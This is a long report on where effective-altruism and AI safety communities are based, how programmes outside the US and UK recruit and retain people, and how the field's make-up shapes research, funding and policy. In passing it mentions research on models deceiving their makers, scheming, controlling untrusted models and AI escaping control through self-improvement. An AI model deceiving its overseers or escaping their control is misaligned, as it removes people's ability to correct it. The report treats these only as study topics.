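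*Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* describes a character based on several real people, who had read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* many times and recognised himself in its hero. He fell in love with Lighthaven, a venue where he could meet brilliant strangers and talk late into the night. According to the post, what he really loved was the people, not the venue. If that is right, a reader in Denver could have much the same experience in a rented hall, as long as enough of those people came.

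London, New York, Chicago, Seattle and Toronto were among the most ethnically diverse of the main hubs in the 2024 EA Survey, so the movement's customs haven't made its hubs uniformly White. Asian respondents were also more common in the English-speaking countries than in continental Europe. An Asian newcomer is therefore more likely to meet other Asian members in London than in most of the movement's other European cities. The five cities were diverse before effective altruism existed, and their universities and employers attract educated people from all over the world. Income and education also influence who joins, so Rethink Priorities warns against comparing members directly with a city's population.

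## Recruiting and building outside the US and UK

Organisers in Nairobi, Buenos Aires and Singapore run local groups, conferences, paid research programmes and shared offices to reach people who haven't moved to a hub and may not want to. They publish far more about how many people applied than about where the applicants live two years later.

### Groups and bootcamps

Local groups cost very little, and many of the strongest are in continental Europe. The Netherlands had about 120 respondents in the 2024 EA Survey, or nearly 7 per million people, compared with 4 in Britain. Rethink Priorities found that Dutch members were fairly old given how long they had been in the movement, and that few were students. Dutch groups may therefore be good at recruiting people who already have jobs. But many of these members are immigrants, and some probably joined before moving to the Netherlands.

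A bootcamp can reach places that have no group yet. ML4Good, which began in France, teaches AI safety in short residential courses, and Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of $140,382 for them. Condor Camp ran a similar event for 24 participants in South Africa in November 2024. Its organisers later reported on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, that eight participants had applied for fellowships and other entry-level positions. All eight passed the first screening, but only about two got further. Six participants, possibly including some of those eight, started AI safety groups at two universities, Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and about two worked on evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute through a group in Cape Town. In the period the report covers, the camp did more to start university groups in South Africa than to place people in jobs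 abroad.

Groups outside the hubs sometimes do work that the whole field uses. Horizon Omega, a small organisation in Montréal, started a newsletter in late 2023 that lists AI safety events and training around the world. According to its *HΩ 2025 Review*, the newsletter grew to more than 1,000 subscribers before another organisation took it over. Horizon Omega's commitments for 2026 included a website for local events and an online and in-person "unconference", where the participants set the programme.

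### Regional conferences and the Australian survey

CEA supports EAGx, a series of regional conferences that local volunteers organise. Australia has had one every year since 2016, except for two years during the pandemic, and India had one in Bengaluru in October 2024. Organisers have also advertised on the EA Forum for people to help run conferences in Singapore and Latin America.

CEA has mostly judged these events by asking attendees what they gained, with the number of new connections per dollar as a key measure. People who enjoyed a conference are likely to overstate its effects. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), in *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*, tried to avoid this bias by not asking about the conference. They were on the committee for the 2023 conference in Melbourne, so they had no obvious reason to want a bad result.

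They sent 21 questions to people who were about to attend, and the same questions to a comparison group who weren't going, drawn largely from the conference mailing list. They repeated the questions about six months later. Respondents reported how many events they had been to, how many people in the movement they knew well enough to ask a favour, how much they had donated, and how they ranked the main causes. They also said when they had last done things such as reading the EA Forum or applying for a job at an EA organisation. Fodor and Tidmarsh then compared the change among attendees with the change among everyone else. (In medicine, a case-control study starts with people who already have the outcome and looks back, so the title is slightly misleading.)

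The two groups' changes did not differ significantly on 19 of the 20 numerical questions. The exception was donations, which fell by A$1,263 among non-attendees and rose by A$43 among attendees. The committee members didn't believe this result, and they were probably right. Many Australians give in June, at the end of the tax year, so the first survey included those gifts and the second didn't. Leaving out three large donors cut the difference to A$341, which was no longer significant.

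The study was very small, with only 38 attendees (about one in seven of those at the conference) and 40 non-attendees completing both rounds. A commenter on the study estimated that a sample this size had about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an average rise of 0.2 points on one of the scales, equivalent to a fifth of attendees moving up one step. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take around 200 people in each group. The result is good evidence against a large change in the typical attendee, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed.

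The two groups were also different from the start. Attendees had about 13 friends in the movement, compared with 5 for non-attendees, but had given about a third as much money. One reader thought this made the comparison invalid. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have changed by the same amount without a conference. That assumption is questionable if the attendees were mostly students and the others mostly had careers. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect this was the case, but they hadn't asked anyone's age.

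CEA's events team replied that it didn't expect to change its strategy. It hopes that a few attendees will find a job, a collaborator or a new plan, and it doesn't expect the average attendee to change much. If one attendee in ten changed career, the sample would include only about four of them, and a question about podcasts wouldn't detect their career changes. One commenter, now a professional community builder, said their first EAGx had changed their career and a later conference had much less effect. Another pointed out that committed people may have little room to become more engaged, especially in Australia, where EAGx is the main event of the year and the most committed make sure to attend.

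One of the Australian organisers suggested that people who were accepted to a conference but couldn't come would be a better comparison group. One conference has too few of them, but CEA could combine several years of conferences in different countries. CEA could also ask where people live and work. The Australian questions didn't cover this, so nobody can tell whether the conference persuaded anyone to stay in Melbourne or to leave for London.

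### Paid research programmes

Since about 2022, ILINA, a programme based in Nairobi, has given people there more time to do research than a weekend event can. Its 2024 call for applicants offered undergraduates a summer seminar in Nairobi or online. Recent graduates could stay on for a part-time project of about three months, with a mentor and $3,500. Past participants had gone on to programmes such as GovAI's research fellowship and a training scheme run by Animal Advocacy Africa.

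Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 to Cecil Abungu, who coordinates ILINA, for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. It said it wanted to enlarge the community of people working on global catastrophic risks, which is a reason to recruit good people anywhere.

In *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, the ILINA Program asks for work on African AI policy, and on how countries that borrow from European AI law should adapt it to "differing capacity and safety goals". It also wants fellows to interview experts and identify threats specific to poorer countries, particularly harms that wouldn't occur without the most advanced AI. A lawyer trained in Nairobi is much better placed to do this work than one trained in London.

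A lack of money limits what ILINA can offer. A 2024 fellow who worked the minimum 20 hours a week earned about $14 an hour, while the coming MATS stipend is about $40 an hour for a 40-hour week. In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, Abungu asked for enough to pay each fellow $12,000, which he said was in line with similar fellowships elsewhere. The appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal.

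The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a newer programme in Cape Town, ran from January to April 2026. AI Safety South Africa organised it with the University of Cape Town and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems and people can work together. Before it began, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow, including a stipend, housing, travel and a share of staff pay. MATS will pay each fellow almost that much in stipend alone. The organisers had money for six fellows but wanted 12 to 15, because a small group gives each person fewer colleagues to learn from.

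The fellowship ended up with ten fellows. About one applicant in a hundred got a place, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, which made it harder to get into than MATS. The foundation, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it. It was partly a programme for Africans and partly an international one held in Africa. The organisers had promised South Africans at least 30 per cent of the places, according to the listing *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, and fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. More than 80 guests came to the closing event.

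The organisers hoped to open a route into research for Africans and to offer a cheaper base than Britain or America to researchers who struggle to get British or American visas. PIBBSS, which helped to run the fellowship, brings people from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety. It has chosen Cape Town for its first winter programme, which starts in November 2026.

In Latin America, the nearest equivalent was a six-month scholarship scheme at the University of Buenos Aires. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*, Open Philanthropy recommended $77,000 for the scheme to develop promising students and encourage AI safety research at the university. Two local researchers, Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé, organised it, and researchers already at the university acted as mentors. This could give the next group of students someone to learn from after the grant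 runs out, but the grant description covers only the plan, so it is unclear whether it worked.

India has far more potential recruits than Argentina, but there is little public information about what happens after events such as EAGxIndia. An Indian who took a fellowship in Cape Town is easier to trace than one who joined a reading group in Bengaluru.

### Singapore and Beijing

Unlike most new locations, Singapore has a government that already spends money on AI safety. Its national AI safety institute draws on the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which has a S$50 million research grant. Singapore AISI's *About Us* lists building a "strong core of talent" among the centre's aims, along with strengthening Singapore's reputation as a trusted place for digital business. A government can support AI safety to strengthen that reputation without sharing the communities'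 views on existential risk.

The separate Singapore AI Safety Hub provides desks and runs events, much as LISA does in London. 112 people came to its launch party. The members who gave talks worked for organisations such as FAR.AI, Truthful AI and Apart Research. A researcher can therefore work for an established employer such as FAR.AI, which also has an office in Berkeley, without leaving Singapore. This keeps people in the city, though the employer will still make many of its decisions elsewhere.

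The hub's first fellowship began on 21 September 2026 and runs until 4 December. It offers S$5,000 a month, housing, travel and up to US$30,000 of computing time per project, according to Singapore AI Safety Hub's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*. It is for researchers who already have a strong technical record, so it won't help many beginners. Its mentors come from Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China as well as from Oxford and FAR.AI, an unusual combination that would be harder to arrange in Washington or Beijing.

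Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety with Chinese companies, researchers and officials, also supplies mentors. It has published reports on the state of AI safety in China since 2023. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, the notes to an interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, lists a framework for managing severe risks that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also lists an assessment of more than 20 models and an article by Tse titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S."

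Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that models' safeguards against misuse were improving but their safety against loss of control was not. In July, Concordia released a new version of its risk-monitoring platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and held a safety forum there with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Chinese scientists. Few people in London could arrange such a meeting, however good their research.

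China also has an official counterpart to the British and American institutes, dating from February 2025 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Chinese concern about AI does not depend on effective altruism. At the 2025 conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo, warned that AI could escape control by improving itself. Recruiting in Beijing is therefore more about finding people who already take this concern seriously than about introducing an unfamiliar idea.

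### When a programme's best people leave

New programmes often advertise their success by listing where their alumni have gone. AI Safety South Africa says its director has helped at least ten people move into the field, including a MATS fellow and an engineer at BlueDot Impact. PIBBSS mentions past fellows at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard. These jobs are impressive and donors recognise the names, but most of the employers are in or near the old hubs, so a programme can look more successful when more of its strongest people leave for those places.

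How much this hurts the local group depends on who leaves. Suppose a programme in Nairobi trains ten people a year, two of whom become good enough to supervise others. If both move to London every year, the local group has 40 more people after five years but nobody to supervise them. If only one leaves each year, the group has five supervisors after five years, who could train the next ten people without help from abroad by taking two each. Losing four average graduates a year would do much less damage than losing both potential supervisors.

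Cape Town doesn't have enough supervisors yet. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors for the 2026 fellowship, from institutions such as MIT, Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. None was based at an African institution. The programme also had research managers on site, including Claude Formanek, then a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town.

People who leave can still help. A Kenyan at GovAI can recommend the next Kenyan applicant, explain how the application works and perhaps bring back contacts that ILINA couldn't otherwise have made. Abungu studied law in Nairobi and then at Harvard, and LawAI's *Cecil Abungu* describes him as a doctoral student at Cambridge who coordinates ILINA. It would also be unfair to ask a graduate from Nairobi to turn down a good job for the sake of her local group, since nobody asks that of a graduate from Leeds.

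Creating jobs people can stay for helps more. Cape Town fellows could seek longer posts at the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched on 28 September 2025 (TechAfrica News, *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety*, 2025). The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* credits Canadian and British development money for the hub, so it doesn't depend on the communities' usual donors.

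The hub also measures success differently. UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* sets targets of training more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries and influencing policy in at least two African countries. An alumnus who takes a job in London adds nothing to the policy target. Development funders don't reward a programme for sending its own people elsewhere, but they can misjudge its results because "influence" is easy to claim and hard to check.

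Few organisers anywhere have good evidence on this. Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering for African machine learning researchers that is independent of the three communities, held its biggest event in 2025. Its *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026) argues that the gathering helps people most with careers, confidence and leadership, but acknowledges that the Indaba hasn't systematically tracked long-term careers. A programme with ten fellows could do so by emailing each of them once a year to ask where they live, who employs them, and whether they still teach or mentor anyone at home.

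### Where to spend the money

Open Philanthropy gave LISA $1,647,005 in March 2025, enough to pay for about 80 fellows in Cape Town. Its grants mentioned above to ILINA's coordinator, AI Safety Argentina and ML4Good, together with $117,000 for AI Safety South Africa, total about $628,000, or 38 per cent of the LISA grant. The comparison is rough because these aren't all of Open Philanthropy's grants outside the hubs, and LISA supports a whole building of researchers.

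People who favour London and Washington argue that a few companies and governments will make the most important decisions, and that these decision-makers listen to advisers they can meet. GovAI reports that it received more requests for advice in 2025 from government bodies and from AI companies writing safety policies. It plans a larger presence in Washington, and its alumni work at Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute. Even an excellent policy paper from Nairobi is unlikely to get as much attention at these institutions as one from London or Washington.

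This argument supports funding work in Beijing about as strongly as in Washington. Chinese companies build advanced models under Chinese rules, and an adviser in London has little access to either the companies or the regulators. The argument also supports work in Brussels, because the European Union makes rules that foreign AI companies must follow. So a funder who chooses places only by their power over AI should spend a good deal outside the US and Britain, but not in countries like Kenya or Argentina.

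The case for Kenya and Argentina is instead that local experts know how AI is used in their countries, can advise their own governments, and may notice dangers that researchers in Berkeley overlook. These claims are reasonable, but the link between Kenyan policy and the behaviour of an American AI company is weak. The ILINA Program treats this link as an open question, and its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* asked fellows to look for "levers" that governments and people in poorer countries could use to make AI development safer. If they find good ones, funders will have a much stronger reason to give.

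The same list includes the question of how to make those governments more concerned about existential risk. That is nearly the opposite of bringing in missing perspectives, since the fellow's task is to pass on a conclusion that comes from outside. Some African critics reject the conclusion. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, argued at an international session on safe and trusted AI for a starting point other than speculative futures. The panel wanted a definition of safety that fits African conditions and moves beyond what the report calls "Western-centric frameworks".

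Others accept more of the field's agenda but object to where it happens. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University, which held a workshop with AI Safety South Africa in March, complains that much safety research "remains concentrated in a small number of institutions in the US and Europe". Not all of them want to copy foreign rules, either. Other countries tend to adopt European rules, which is known as the Brussels effect. Karabo Mokoena declared in the title of a talk for AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks* that "the Brussels Effect Stops Here", but that South Africa should still borrow parts of the EU's AI Act.

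Some funders outside the communities take the critics' view. The European AI & Society Fund supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries in 2025, and more than half of its grantees work on social and environmental justice. The fund gives as its reason "the pressing need for those most affected by AI to shape its future". On that view, a warehouse worker in Poland managed by an algorithm has a claim to be heard whether or not she can reduce the risk of extinction. A funder trying to reduce that risk will choose different people, even in the same country.

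Another argument for Cape Town doesn't depend on African policy. If a fellowship there can train researchers as well as one in Berkeley for much less money, and turns away 99 applicants in 100, a few more places are probably good value. Adding five fellows to the 2026 group would have cost about $100,000. But fellows start looking for jobs in the fourth month, and unless a South African university or a remote employer can hire them, they will still need visas.

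## How far the communities' make-up shapes AI safety research and politics

A researcher in Nairobi might study how a lender's software treats farmers, while one in Berkeley studies whether a model might deceive its makers. Both work on harm from AI, but only the Berkeley researcher would find it easy to get a job at an AI safety organisation. Critics think this keeps the communities' membership narrow, because people study the dangers that worry them and their friends, and newcomers judge the field by what it studies. Those with other worries go elsewhere, so new recruits resemble existing members.

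*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) warns that presenting safety as mainly about existential risk may exclude researchers who approach AI safety from other angles, and may turn people who doubt the forecasts of extinction against safety measures in general. Its review, mostly of peer-reviewed papers, found much work on the flaws of current systems, which researchers can do without any opinion on extinction.

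The critics could be wrong if members from other places and backgrounds would study much the same problems, or if outsiders stay away for reasons unrelated to the research, such as rent and visas.

### Safety and ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, are the obvious collaborators for AI safety researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and used those scores to score each author. They then linked co-authors, leaving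 out anyone with only one paper.

In this network of 4,564 authors, 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. If authors had kept the same number of links but chosen their co-authors at random, about half the links would have done so. The two groups are also further apart than they would be by chance. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other in five co-authorship steps, against 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

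The 83 per cent same-side figure overstates how far safety and ethics researchers avoid each other, because a shared paper's score counts towards both co-authors' labels and makes those labels more likely to match. Roytburg and Miller also describe these links as joining people who work exclusively on one subject, which can't be right. Someone with only safety papers cannot have written one with someone who has only ethics papers, so no link would cross between the sides. The count must therefore assign authors with mixed records, who make up 51 per cent of the network, to one side or the other. When Roytburg and Miller instead linked papers that had an author in common, the same-side figure fell to 71 per cent, and fewer than half of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers.

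They also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest co-authorship routes between the fields. But the figure is still 53 per cent when the field labels are assigned at random, so most of this concentration arises because a few scientists have a great many co-authors.

The two groups disagree about what matters. Some ethics researchers argue that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from harms that people, often poor or from minorities, already suffer. Some engineers reply that a demand for justice is hard to turn into a change to a model. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social than intellectual, since both groups study, for example, why a model gives the answer it does. Their network can't show who created the barriers. It also has no data on where authors live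 or whether they belong to effective altruism, so it shows a gap between the two fields but not whether the communities' make-up caused it.

### What the papers are about

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by subject, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

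Silva's definitions produce part of this result. Under the classification instructions, studies of social bias counted as ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a problem of advanced AI, so a paper on how a chatbot treats Black users would normally count as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and offers evidence that depends less on the labels. Of the 254 papers in either class that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5 per cent of all the papers. A student who cares about racial bias would therefore find little about it at the conferences where most safety researchers publish.

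Only 28 of the safety papers Silva counted, or 1.3 per cent, were on four subjects closely tied to catastrophe: scheming by AI systems, ways to control an untrusted model, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological risks. Almost three-quarters were on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Nearly all the papers relied on automatic measurements, and about 1 per cent studied people.

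Silva attributes the neglect of racial harm to the intellectual roots of the safety movement, which some scholars trace to eugenics. Machine learning conferences' preference for results that a researcher can score on a computer would also explain much of the pattern, since neither racism nor human extinction fits that format easily. Silva didn't check how often ordinary machine learning papers mention harm to people, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

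### Insularity as members see it

Members of the AI safety community make some of the same criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety*, FAR.AI's summary of a series of interviews, reports what 17 AI safety experts said when asked what big mistakes the community had made. Among the most common answers were too much abstract theory, which nine people mentioned, and too much insularity, which eight mentioned. Some of the eight wanted better relations with AI ethics or with universities. Others complained about jargon, or said that young computer scientists undervalue what social scientists know about how people come to share norms. One suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists preferred to work with people who thought like them.

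At least eight of the 17 interviewees thought the field was too insular. The interviewer didn't ask everyone about this, so the other nine may have agreed, disagreed or not thought of it. The choice of interviewees matters more. A reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, which introduced the results, thought the interviewees were culturally and intellectually much closer to Open Philanthropy than the people who wrote another paper were. If so, even people close to the field's main funder find it too closed, but the interviews leave out the reasons of anyone who had given up and left.

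Several replies to *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* defended the community. One researcher argued that terms like "x-risk" are useful because people need a short name for the idea. He also thought the early neglect of politics might have been sensible, since the first rationalists were so bad at it that they would probably have failed. One of the 17 had similarly defended early theoretical work, saying there were no capable general-purpose models to test. The researcher replied that people could still have run useful experiments on narrower systems, such as programs that play Go, several years before they did.

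Transformer's article on insularity describes how close ties could narrow the research. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, said it was "so much easier" to take on someone he already knew, because he had to vet strangers. This is reasonable for a team of four, but when most teams hire this way, applicants with no friends in the field face extra work at each one.

Transformer's main example of a crowded research topic is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers. Some language researchers complained that newcomers kept rediscovering methods already known in language research. But academics also took up the topic, because students wanted supervisors for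 it and grants were available. A few funders and one company can therefore influence the work of professors outside these communities. Their influence has limits, since Google DeepMind later cut back some of its work in the area.

A closed group may also check its own results poorly. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to disprove its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations at some length. This was a pilot in which a single reader assessed only ten papers, so the true rate of outside checking could be as high as about 28 per cent. New papers can also rarely cite replications of themselves. Navaie did not examine papers from other branches of machine learning, so the result doesn't show that AI safety research is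 checked less than work in neighbouring fields. It is a good reason to do the larger study that Navaie has planned.

### Priorities in different countries

If living in America or Britain strongly affected what people thought important, members there should have different priorities from members elsewhere. Rethink Priorities tested this with the 2024 EA Survey. It scored each respondent by comparing their average rating of four causes (AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and existential risk in general) with their average rating of global health and mental health. A higher score means a stronger leaning towards longtermist causes.

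Among the countries with at least 100 respondents, Britain scored significantly higher than the United States and the Netherlands, but the differences were small. The gap of about 0.18 points between Britain and the United States accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation among respondents in the two countries. Members also ranked the causes in a fairly similar general order everywhere.

The survey is good evidence that where members live has no large effect on the movement's priorities, so moving some of them from Berkeley to Amsterdam would probably change little. Recruiting different people in Amsterdam might change more. Members everywhere read the same websites, and people who find the ideas unconvincing rarely join or answer the survey. A movement that attracted only one kind of person would have similar priorities in every country, and the survey can't show what the people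 who never joined would have chosen.

Looking outside the communities for experts wouldn't necessarily produce a more varied group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 specialists in AI risk. Among those who named their type of employer, 45 per cent worked at universities and only 4 per cent at companies building the most advanced AI. Among those who gave a region, 43 per cent were in North America, 36 per cent in Europe and two people in Africa. Men made up 68.4 per cent, almost exactly their share of the 2024 EA Survey. Nearly all the panellists had at least two years' professional experience, and most had also published several substantial works on the subject. Choosing people with that background favours places that already have jobs in the field. A government that consulted this panel instead of effective altruists would hear from people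 with different training, but hardly any more Africans or women.

### Who writes safety papers now

If most AI safety researchers came from outside these communities, the communities' narrow membership might have little effect on the research. To test this, one project had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and mid-2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. The annual number rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3 per cent of that year's accepted papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3 per cent, even though NeurIPS had not yet met in 2026.

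The project then searched the safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers contained at least one. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available did, or 16 per cent. Nine papers are too few to give a precise starting point, but about 600 of some 2,300 papers over the whole period contained one, which implies a share of about a third before 2026. Even if all 45 of the 2026 papers with missing text contained one, that year's share would be only about 20 per cent.

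The number of papers linked to the known organisations and funders grew 30-fold, while the number without such a link grew from 4 to about 800. The people who wrote those 800 papers probably include many doctoral students who chose safety as they might have chosen computer vision, because it was an active subject with willing supervisors. An interpretability researcher at Harvard told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that universities had no shortage of students for it. Nobody seems to have asked the people behind the 800 papers how they came to the subject, or whether they have heard of LessWrong.

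The search can miss members of the communities. Someone who has read LessWrong since school and now works at a university in Texas wouldn't be counted unless the paper thanks a known funder. The search can also count people who aren't members, because the list included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mila, a large research institute in Montreal, and many of their staff have no connection with effective altruism. The 16 per cent is therefore a rough measure of how much institutions associated with safety contribute to conference papers, not of how many authors belong to the communities.

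Conference papers are also only part of the communities' research, much of which appears on forums or in reports, and they leave out a good deal of what the communities discuss every day. The project found just nine papers on AI control and five on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the problem.

### Four ways to count safety research

Who appears to lead AI safety research depends largely on the definition used to count safety papers. The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research around the world. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO says it aims to include everything commonly connected with AI safety, security and similar concerns, and warns that its classifier makes mistakes.

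| Count | What it treats as safety | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | anything commonly linked to safety or security | about 56,000 (2019–2024) |
| Roytburg and Miller | papers that match safety keywords, including many on robustness | 2,874, plus 609 that also match ethics keywords (2020–2025) |
| Silva | aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI | 2,182 (2020–2025) |
| Three-conference project | the safety of the most advanced models, without general reliability or fairness | 2,328 (2019–2026) |

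ETO's total is an estimate from its country figures. An engineer who makes a factory camera more reliable in poor light might count as a safety researcher for ETO but not for Silva, who puts general reliability in a separate class.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) added work to its collection of safety papers from a list of organisations and individuals that includes Anthropic, Redwood Research, MIRI and METR. This is a sensible way to find papers that a keyword search would miss. But anyone who used such a list to test whether these organisations dominate safety research would find that they do, because the list counts their work as safety research by definition.

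The 150 papers from 2026 show how much the definition of the field matters. They make up 16 per cent of safety papers under the three-conference project's definition. ETO counts more than 9,000 articles in an average year, and the 150 papers would be less than 2 per cent of a field that size. In a collection of only the listed organisations' papers, they would be 100 per cent.

The definition also changes which countries seem to matter. A broad count of research puts China second and makes Britain fairly minor, while a count of organisations that identify with AI safety reverses their places. In ETO's count, the United States had 21 per cent of safety articles from 2019 to 2024, China 12 per cent, Germany 5 per cent and Britain 4 per cent. Among the most cited articles, the United States had 30 per cent, China 16 per cent and Britain 6 per cent. The United States had fewer than twice as many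 articles as China, but almost 12 times as many jobs in the 2025 tally of AI safety organisations. Britain had 26 per cent of those jobs.

ETO's percentages are rough. Some articles have no information on where their authors work, which lowers every country's share, and the count leaves out articles published only in Chinese. In an earlier edition, covering 2018 to 2023, the United States had 30 per cent of about 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. In the later edition, covering 2019 to 2024, it had only 11,829, even though research was growing quickly. ETO must have changed its data or methods, so the drop from 30 to 21 per cent doesn't show an American decline. The contrast with the tally of jobs is far too large for such changes to explain.

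China's growth does seem real, since the figures within ETO's later edition show annual output rising by 365 per cent in China and 66 per cent in the United States. India's output grew even faster, from a low base. Indian researchers produced 2,327 articles, almost as many as British researchers, though others cited their work much less often. Few of them can have come through effective altruism, which had only a few dozen survey respondents in India.

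### Money, jobs and policy

The communities have much more influence over money than over papers. In the three-conference project, 120 safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, while ten acknowledged the next most common philanthropic funder. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of advanced AI. American government agencies have so far shown little interest in funding alignment research. Without a grant from Coefficient Giving, a professor can still write papers on a university salary, but a non-profit with ten staff may have to close.

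Funding in turn influences who gets jobs, and so do personal connections. Transformer gives the example of METR, which began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and has hired people from 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving. Transformer reported that Christiano was head of safety at the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. None of this shows that anyone behaved badly. Experienced people in a small field will tend to know each other, and METR may well have chosen the best candidates. But a newcomer with a dozen conference papers and no friends in Berkeley would find it harder to enter this network than to get a paper into NeurIPS.

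The communities' ideas about catastrophe, which hardly appear in conference papers, are prominent in the policies of AI companies. Silva describes the frameworks in which leading developers say what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Most set thresholds for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. These documents influence which tests companies build and which specialists they hire, so a researcher who studies discrimination may find no vacancy on a company's safety team, even if many researchers at conferences work on the same subject.

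Former members of these communities founded or worked at several of the companies, so the communities probably had some influence on those thresholds. The resemblance doesn't prove this, because companies and governments have their own reasons to fear a chemical attack, and discrimination law already covers some of the harms the frameworks leave out.

Connections can also be a handicap in politics. In September 2025, Leicht reported in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that senior Trump administration officials were watching where AI safety groups got their money and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the main funders. He also discussed the Senate's 99-vote rejection of a ban on state AI laws. He gave much of the credit to public opposition channelled by the populist Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and said PauseAI's campaigners had played a small part in comparison.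 On that account, people outside the communities did more for one of the communities' political aims than the communities' own network did.

### Whether to build a wider public base

Some advocates think AI safety needs many more supporters who have no connection with the communities. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The article argues that a movement strong enough to pressure companies would have to include graduates who can't find work, women whom strangers have humiliated with fake nude images, and the Kenyan workers who screen violent material for AI firms.

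Alex McCoy, who builds alliances at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks Congress will pass laws on AI regardless and will listen to whichever groups organise. McCoy expects those laws to leave out the concerns of people worried about extinction if they stay out of ordinary politics. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but would start with parents' fears for their children and neighbours' objections to data centres.

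Public opinion gives them some support. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the European think tank CFG with Seismic and the agency Blue State, suggests that this is because people avoid thinking about death, find rapid growth hard to imagine and see no connection between extinction and their own lives, whereas they can easily picture losing a job. The poll also found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, so a lack of concern can't explain why women are scarce in AI safety, especially in technical posts. They might be worried about things the field doesn't study, or they might be scarce because most technical recruits come from computer science, but the poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

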